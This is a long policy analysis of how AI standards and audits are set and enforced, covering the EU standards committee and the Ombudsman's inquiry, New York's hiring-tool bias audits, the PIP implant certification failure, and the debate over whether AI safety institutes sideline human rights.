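European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contains 13 questions about how the Commission monitors the work, how transparent the process is and who takes part. She also asked to inspect internal documents, including a list of members with their affiliations. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for the standards bodies' output or methods, which Anjinho found hard to reconcile with recent case law.

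In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail. It explained that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A Microsoft employee appointed by Ireland would appear simply as an Irish expert. But the Commission had written in January 2025 that minutes go onto the platform after every meeting, and its reply to the Ombudsman mentions five officials in one unit who can log in to JTC 21's folders. Those officials could apparently read the minutes, even if nobody sent them.

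The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but not a reason to keep the experts' employers secret, since disclosure would exclude nobody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, and it is not obvious why publishing a list of names and employers would reduce their sales.

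In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying its role but asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means it had to make the standards bodies more open. She also noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

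The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and properly reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also noted its efforts to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

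The decision is a partial defeat for the critics, because an independent official examined the Commission's supervision and found it adequate. It does not settle whether the committee is balanced, because the Ombudsman oversees only EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. Her suggestions also do not bind the Commission. A court would have to settle the open legal question, but Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask the Commission to reconsider its refusal to release the documents, which is normally the step before a lawsuit.

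### More open ways to draft

Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, identify hard and soft mechanisms by which the Commission can influence standards bodies and what they produce. Funding is probably one of them. In its planned reform of the regulation on standardisation, the Commission envisages a minimum level of participation for affected groups in committees that the EU helps to fund, stronger voting rights for those groups, and more openness about who takes part. KAN (2025), a German body that works on occupational safety in standards, welcomed all three and wants participation to be free for people whom a standard affects.

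Voting rights would be the biggest change and the hardest to reconcile with a system in which countries vote. With a vote alongside 34 national bodies, ETUC would still lose most divided ballots, but it would be harder to ignore in close votes.

In the United States, by contrast, NIST staff write the guidance, publish drafts free of charge and invite comments from anyone, as they are now doing with the draft on uplift studies. Companies can send longer comments than a claimants' association and have more people to write them, but no outside group has a vote. This leaves more power with government officials, which is an advantage only while the public trusts them. But it lets a welfare claimant or her lawyer read each version and see what changed. If JTC 21 published the comments it received and the working groups' answers, outsiders could find out what happened to the trade unions' comments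 of June 2025.

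## Whether standards and audits protect people in practice

Even standards written openly help people only if they change what companies do. It is too early to tell whether the EU's AI standards will, because the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. More is known about New York City, which in July 2023 became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Researchers and state auditors have since checked what employers did.

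### What New York makes employers measure

The City of New York's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that screens candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

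impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat anything lower as a rough sign of discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. If a tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

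Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.3 has complied with the law and may keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What 391 employers published

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search employers' websites in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had posted both.

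The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some had no openings in New York, and some may not use such tools. Others may have decided that the law does not cover their tools. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. Two employers could buy identical software, and only the one that gave the score more weight would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot distinguish an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

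Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. The law gives employers a reason to withhold low ratios, because publishing one provides evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day.

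Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public list. They found 116 audits, and 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies are compatible because each audit contains many ratios and the second sample is larger and later. Some employers do publish unflattering results, but the audits covered only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, nearly all of which use software to track applicants.

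### How a tool can pass

An employer can avoid the metric by deciding that the law doesn't apply, and one that accepts the audit can still get a good ratio from a tool that treats applicants badly.

Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. An audit that uses the median as its cut-off gives women an impact ratio of 1, which indicates parity. The employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 men and four women. Women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview, but the audit doesn't show this because it didn't measure the cut-off the employer used.

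Missing data can hide a gap too. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Let *n* be the number of known applicants from a group, *s* the number of them who advanced, and *x* the number of applicants whose group nobody recorded. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be somewhere in this range:

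s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

In the example where 40 of 100 women advanced, adding 25 unknown applicants gives a selection rate between 0.32 and 0.52. Since the men's rate is 0.5, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04. On this deliberately extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios that the researchers could test might really have been below 0.8. The figure was 28 per cent if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else.

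An auditor may also use "test data" when an employer has too little of its own. At least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores, which would tend to give every group a similar rate whatever the real tool did. Auditors may pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) traces part of the problem to the city's rules, which let auditors decide how to access a tool and what evidence to collect.

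The law does not require figures on age or disability, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as Native American and Pacific Islander applicants often did. Better rules could fix much of this, for example by making auditors test the cut-off that the employer actually uses. But a single ratio still could not establish equal treatment, because different measures of equality conflict when groups differ.

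### Waiting for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years. The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

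The department had not asked to enforce Local Law 144. Mayuga (2025), its commissioner at the time, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, reports that the department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations. The department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violations without them.

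A lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply with this law. Candidates would have to make the complaints, and they may not know that an employer used a tool if it failed to tell them.

Enforcement may be improving. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, who took over the department this year. The two studies and the state audit all cover the period before he arrived.

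Newer state laws rely more on liability. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, does not require audits either, but courts may consider a company's anti-bias testing when someone sues. This gives employers a better reason to test than New York's law does, because a careful test can help them in court. But the public gets fewer figures, because employers don't have to publish the results.

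### Certified breast implants

A stricter system, with outside inspectors and a legal ban on unapproved products, can also fail. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. Under EU law, these needed approval from a *notified body*, a private organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. PIP's notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, first approved the company's quality system in 1997. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper silicone gel than the one in its approved design.

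TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. The French health regulator discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010. By then PIP had sold almost a million defective implants worldwide, with an estimated 400,000 victims.

PIP's own accounts contained evidence of the fraud. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a decision of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, records that in 2004 the company bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department that year. To spot the problem, they would have had to compare the amount of gel bought with the number of implants made.

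TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) gives the certifier's side. PIP hid its use of another gel and showed auditors false records, and a criminal court found that TÜV was a victim of the fraud. TÜV's legal role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. This fairly describes quality certification, and it is also the main weakness of relying on it. A patient who saw the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, would probably have assumed that someone had checked what was inside.

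### What the courts decided about patients

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV, a notified body, for €40,000. A German appeal court rejected her claim partly because it thought a notified body's work was not meant to protect patients. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in 2017. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the Court saw the role's purpose as protecting end users, but left national courts to decide whether a patient could claim damages.

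The Court also held that a certifier, known as a notified body, had no general obligation to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there were signs that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation applied this test and confirmed that TÜV was liable. It considered the mismatch between gel and implants an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. PIP's deception did not excuse TÜV, because a careful enough inspection could have uncovered it. The court still overturned parts of the lower courts' rulings, including some on the period for which TÜV was responsible, and sent those questions to a court in Lyon.

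Patients waited 13 years after the fraud was discovered for a final ruling on liability, and many claims failed for lack of evidence. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) accepted claims from 13,456 women but rejected those of another 6,205 whose documents did not establish that they had the certified model.

The EU responded to the scandal with a 2017 regulation that introduced surprise inspections of manufacturers at least once every five years. In France, a March 2024 order required the use of a breast implant registry, and ANSM's *Bilan de matériovigilance sur les prothèses mammaires* (2026) examines how the requirement affected the regulator's data on incidents.

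The PIP case bears directly on the AI Act. EN 18286 covers quality management, so a provider could have excellent procedures and still have a bad fraud model. The French rulings suggest that an outside assessor could be liable to the people a system harms. But the providers of most high-risk systems assess their own systems, so a claimant wrongly flagged by one of them would have no certifier to sue.

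### Certificates for AI management

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the global standard for managing AI, also covers an organisation's procedures. An applicant must comply with 38 controls on matters such as policies, impact assessments and data management, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that it was the first major cloud provider to get a certificate, which covers services including Bedrock, its platform for building on AI models. A year later it passed a follow-up audit "with no findings". ISO (2025) has published a standard for the bodies that issue these certificates, ISO/IEC 42006. This should make their audits more consistent.

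The total number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is harder to establish. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 16 management standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. It reports about 1.47 million certificates for the general quality standard ISO 9001 and about 97,000 for the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. The Cloud Security Alliance described a market trend, expecting demand in 2025 to match or exceed that of 2024, but gave no count.

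All of this is evidence of adoption. AWS's clean audit means the company ran its management system as the standard requires. It does not show how often a customer's application on Bedrock wrongly rejects someone, and PIP also had a long series of clean inspections. To find out whether certification reduces harm, researchers would need to compare complaints or error rates at similar companies with and without a certificate, ideally before and after certification. Even then, careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate, so a lower error rate at certified companies would not prove that certification caused it.

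The NIST framework is even harder to assess because there are no certificates to count, and a company can claim to follow it after adopting very little of it. Laws in Texas and elsewhere that reward companies for following the framework show that legislators trust it, but a legal defence can lead more companies to adopt a framework without making it effective.

### Where standards have reduced harm

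Child-resistant medicine packaging is a standard that worked. A US law of 1970 led to a test in which at least 85 per cent of a panel of children under five must fail to open the package within five minutes. Older adults must be able to open it, so a manufacturer can't pass with a package that nobody can open. The economist Gregory Rodgers estimated in 1996 that the packaging had cut young children's death rate from swallowing prescription medicines by about 45 per cent. The test works because it closely resembles the event it is meant to prevent, and poisoning deaths are easy enough to count that researchers could check whether they fell.

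Aviation standards cover more complicated systems and depend on institutions that keep correcting them. Airlines must report serious incidents, pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence, and in many countries an investigator independent of the regulator examines crashes. Airlines and manufacturers also face large claims when passengers die. Independent inspection matters even in this industry. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the American regulator before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

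These cases suggest that a standard is likely to protect people when harm is measurable, incidents are reported, someone is liable and inspections are independent. AI systems now meet these conditions only in part.

| Condition | Hiring tools in New York | High-risk systems under the EU AI Act | Frontier models in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Partly: gaps between some groups | Varies by use; no set level for bias | Partly: tests of dangerous capabilities |
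| Incident reporting | Individual complaints, which are rare | Providers will have to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | No duty to tell the government |
| Liability | City fines and general discrimination law | Fines, plus discrimination and data protection law | General law only |
| Independent inspection | Auditors whom the employer hires | Mostly self-assessment, with later checks by regulators | Voluntary testing by AISI |

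When AI harms someone's rights, the first condition is the hardest to meet. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has won much larger cases for job seekers under a simpler rule, which bans employment agencies from charging fees in advance. One agency must pay $2,266,500 in penalties and more than $979,600 in restitution, according to the department's *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers*. A job seeker knows that she paid a fee and may have a receipt, but she may never learn that a biased tool played a part in her rejection.

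The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can sue its maker without proving negligence. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination alone, so a rejected applicant would still have to rely on discrimination law.

The welfare office's fraud model could come closer to meeting the conditions than a hiring tool, because the office eventually learns about some of its mistakes. If the law required the office to report how many payments it suspended and how many it later restored, a regulator could compare the two figures every month, much as TÜV's auditors could have compared the gel with the implants. The comparison would miss claimants who never appealed, so the regulator would also need to investigate a random sample of unchallenged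 suspensions.

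## The claim that safety institutes push rights off the agenda

A regulator that investigated suspended payments would need staff, money and political support. Some critics think that AI safety institutes make all of these harder to get. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The institutes define safety narrowly, as protection against the worst dangers of the most advanced models.
2. Public attention, public money and legislators' time are limited.
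3. Harms to rights therefore get less of each than they otherwise would.

These two premises don't establish the conclusion. A minister who didn't spend the morning on biological weapons might spend it on broadband rather than welfare fraud models. The critics have to show that safety work takes time and money from rights in particular, and rule out other reasons why rights got less attention in the same years.

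### The guest list at Bletchley Park

Much of the early criticism concerned the Bletchley Park summit. In *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, published in PoliticsHome, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty International complained that most guests came from a narrow section of the AI industry. A few civil society members received late invitations, but "no human rights groups were in the room". They feared that the new British institute would copy the summit's focus on long-term risks from frontier models. They also noted that the plans for testing models included no established way to measure effects on human rights.

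The organisers had said beforehand that they did not mean to play down bias and discrimination, but thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle them better. One of the summit's four discussions of risk did cover democracy, human rights and fairness. Leaving most of this work to other bodies makes some sense, because a pandemic started with AI's help would cross borders, while the harm from a city's fraud model mostly would not. But a human rights group that wasn't invited had no chance to dispute that choice.

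Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions, accepted that governments should pay attention to speculative threats to national security. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, he complained that frontier risk already had the support of well-funded organisations and eager journalists, and that a government could have done more good by supporting people with less power. He suggested that the new institutes help check high-risk systems under the AI Act and find ways to involve citizens' assemblies in AI development.

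Six months later, testing methods had become part of the reason for the narrow focus. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), which drew on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations, concluded that existing tests favour some kinds of risk and are "particularly poorly suited" to assessing effects on minoritised communities. An institute can test a model's knowledge of chemistry without knowing who will use the model, but to test whether a product treats welfare claimants unfairly, it would need to know about the claimants and how the welfare office uses the output. So even an institute that cared equally about both risks would probably produce more results about chemistry.

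### What the new names changed

The British government made the narrow remit explicit on 14 February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

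Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the government was failing to address harms it had earlier committed to tackling through its AI institute. The government institute's own wording supports him. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, by the human rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa, compares the institute's earlier and later public materials. It reports that "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience" and that references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to "individual welfare" had gone.

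Both sides may be partly right. The institute had listed unequal outcomes among its concerns, but most of its known evaluations were about other dangers. The renaming probably ended a promise to work on unequal outcomes more than it ended any actual work on them. That still matters, because campaigners could have held the institute to the promise.

Other critics had different worries. AI Now, an American research institute that studies the power of technology companies, did not mention bias in its response. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) was concerned about the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and warned that superficial checks could clear frontier models for military use before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be independent of partnerships with industry. In the same press release, the government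 had announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) instead called for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would promote the use of AI rather than study its risks.

The new remit still covered some present harms, including some violations of rights. The government gave the institute a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which seriously violate the rights of the children in them. The remit seems to include harms caused by criminals and hostile states but not those caused by lawful institutions. For example, it covers a fraudster who uses a model to rob pensioners but not a welfare office that uses one to suspend their payments.

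In the United States, the focus began to narrow while President Biden was still in office. Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society attended the workshop in November 2023 at which NIST began setting up the American institute. NIST had proposed a working group on "Society and Technology", and she asked that every other group also address concerns such as discrimination. Oduro (2025) says in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that this did not happen, and that the proposed group became one on "Safety & Security". This is some of the better evidence for the agenda argument, because Biden's administration supported work on AI and civil rights.

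The changes under President Trump went much further. Rachovitsa reports that NIST told scientists who partner with the US centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expects of members. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended deleting references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's risk management framework. This could have effects well beyond the centre, because companies and state laws rely on the framework.

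### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI give a more detailed record. Rights moved down a list, while the dangers that institutes test for stayed at the top. The code is a voluntary guide to the duties that the AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chaired the International AI Safety Report.

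The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination (DLA Piper, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*). The third draft treated discrimination as an optional risk, according to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025). Lazaro Cabrera and Harris took part in the drafting, and Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary adviser.

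| Version | Risks that developers always had to assess | Place of rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Discrimination compulsory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still included discrimination | Other rights on a list of "additional" risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | All on an optional list, including discrimination, privacy and child abuse images |
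| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Developers must consider rights when listing possible risks, but can then set them aside |

Automated AI research also lost its separate entry, but the final code includes it as one way people could lose control of AI. The code does not include discrimination under another risk in this way, although its entry on manipulation mentions exploiting people because of protected characteristics.

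The third draft of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) required developers to define an unacceptable level of risk only for the four compulsory risks, so they did not have to define one for discrimination, which was optional. The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that outside assessors had to examine only the risks the developer had identified. They therefore had no duty to ask why discrimination was missing.

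The final version, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, no longer calls these risks optional. A developer must list risks that its model might pose, using five broad types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. The examples include discrimination, privacy and child abuse images. But the developer then considers the nature of each risk, and one "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is "specific to high-impact capabilities". The AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

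Suppose the welfare office uses a general-purpose model to summarise claimants' letters, and the summaries make people who write in a regional dialect sound less credible. The developer would have to consider discrimination. If older models had the same fault, the developer could conclude that the risk was not specific to the newest capabilities and stop assessing it. Even if the developer continued to assess discrimination, it could use other criteria instead of the measurable risk levels that the code requires for the four specified risks.

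The drafters said they made the change partly to make compliance easy, by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. They also argued that harms to rights arise mostly in finished systems, whose providers are better placed to deal with them. They read the AI Act as covering only risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities, and thought other laws dealt better with the rest.

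CDT answered the last point law by law:

- The AI Act's rules on rights apply mainly to high-risk systems. They may not apply to other products built on a model, and a provider can often do little about a fault in a model it bought.
- Data protection law covers privacy, but regulators judge case by case whether it applies to a particular model.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
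- The Digital Markets Act covers a short list of dominant companies and does not require any assessment of rights.

CDT also argued that discrimination is related to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Given that evidence, the developer of the letter-reading model could not easily dismiss the dialect problem.

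CDT's joint letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) challenged the drafters' first reason, stating that only one of the company frameworks they had cited made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child abuse material. The lead negotiators of the AI Act sent a separate letter of protest. The legal dispute is hard to settle because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions both high-impact capabilities and fundamental rights. The drafters' reading fits the first phrase but gives the second little effect.

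Rights groups and safety researchers shared some concerns. The Future Society, which works on the governance of advanced AI, signed the joint letter, and the signatories quoted the International AI Safety Report, which lists bias and privacy violations among the established harms of general-purpose models. Some of the pressure to shorten the list came from concern about competitiveness. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues describe a workshop where a participant spoke of reducing the demands on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI.

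The safety agenda may still have influenced what stayed in the final code. When the drafters looked for something that companies could accept, they found frameworks about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and nothing as developed for rights. Rights can be displaced in this way even if nobody thinks discrimination is unimportant. The displacement could also continue, because under the final code developers are to take account of information from the international network of safety institutes, if the AI Office endorses the network for that purpose. If the institutes don't study discrimination, they will have little to tell developers about it.

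### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other fears

The claim about limited attention was already common before the Bletchley summit. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, an argument that *Big bang, low bar* argues against. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's existence must not distract policymakers.

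In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from those harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

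The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
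| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and these values include a correction for the number of comparisons.

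The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate more statements. Based on the third experiment's published figures, the true effect on perceived impact was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a large distraction effect is unlikely. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

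This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people forget about bias. But people can rate every risk as more worrying, while institutions have to divide a limited budget among them. The participants were also members of the public reading a few headlines, whereas the critics are mostly concerned about officials who hear the same message for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on institutions, funding and regulators as an open question. Hoes concludes, as reported by the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

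Some writers expect attention to one AI danger to help with others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* advises readers to assume that claims that one worry distracts from another are false. For example, a law that let officials inspect models for dangerous knowledge of biology could also let them test for discrimination. Existential warnings may also capture limited public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public engagement. Concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

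### Money and legislative time

The evidence about money is weaker. Marsh contrasts the €113 million that technology companies spent on lobbying the EU in one year with the roughly €2 million a year that the European AI & Society Fund spent on advocacy for rights and democracy. The first figure is more than fifty times the second, but it covers the whole technology industry's lobbying, including on taxes, competition and much else, so the comparison doesn't show that safety work took money from rights groups.

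Some American rights groups received larger grants after warnings of extinction became prominent in early 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023 it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest. These examples are hard to reconcile with a rapid diversion of private money, though they cover only a few donors, and foundations plan their grants long in advance.

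Public funding in Britain was much more unequal. The government's main example of its work on bias, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, offered up to £400,000 when it opened in October 2023, while the safety institute had £100 million until 2030. But redirecting the safety institute's whole budget would have paid for only about one year of an established safety regulator, which the Ada Lovelace Institute says costs more than £100 million a year to run.

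Policymakers addressed both safety and rights in 2023 and 2024. The EU finished the AI Act, with its rules on welfare, hiring and policing, while the institutes were getting started. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with both dangerous frontier models and AI in housing, health care and criminal justice. Nolan and Maryam, who disliked the Bletchley summit, praised the order for not setting innovation against rights.

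The EU's later timetable looks more like displacement. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The main duties for high-risk systems, which matter most to welfare claimants and job applicants, were due on the same day until the EU postponed them. Its official reasons had little to do with fear of extinction. The code's safety chapter took nine months to write, and its chairs expected it to apply to between five and 15 companies, while the late standards for high-risk systems have to cover thousands of uses. Rules on a narrow subject can be enforced first because they are easier to finish, even if no legislator thinks the subject more important.

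### Governments, growth and national security

Changes of government explain some of the decline in attention to rights, but less in Britain than in America. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government chose the focus on frontier models in 2023, and Labour's Peter Kyle made the exclusion of bias explicit in 2025, so the narrow remit survived an election. The Labour government may have had diplomatic reasons for stating the exclusion publicly. It renamed the institute a few days after the Paris AI summit, where Britain and the United States both refused to sign the joint statement and the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Kyle also mentioned bias and freedom of speech together, which matched American complaints about AI, though the timing does not prove he was responding to them.

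In the United States, the change of government explains far more. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, including its provisions on both frontier safety and civil rights. NIST likewise removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to partners. Officials dropped both in favour of competitiveness and national security, whereas fairness should have gained room if safety had been crowding it out. Oduro points out that the renamed centre's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which gives it little reason to promote rights law, whatever its view of extinction risk.

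Industrial policy was important in Britain too. The government presented the renaming as a way to build public confidence in AI, increase its use and so raise economic growth. In Brussels, the desire to keep companies willing to sign the code made it harder to require them to assess a long list of risks. Such pressures would probably have weakened protections for rights even if nobody had founded a safety institute.

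The agenda argument is strongest as an explanation of which protections survived these pressures. Governments that wanted less regulation kept their testing bodies because the work was also useful for national security. Work on discrimination had no such support from the security services. The idea of AI safety contributed because it singles out a few dangers as the most serious, and UK government officials used this to justify leaving bias out. This effect is smaller than critics usually claim, and the evidence for it is circumstantial.

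### Leaving rights to the regulators

The institutes' supporters reply that a technical body should stay out of questions that belong to regulators, courts and elected politicians. Kyle made a version of this argument in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where he said that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and did not decide what counts as bias. Critics who object to standards committees deciding what equal treatment means should find this hard to dismiss, because a closed team of government scientists would have no more legitimacy to decide it.

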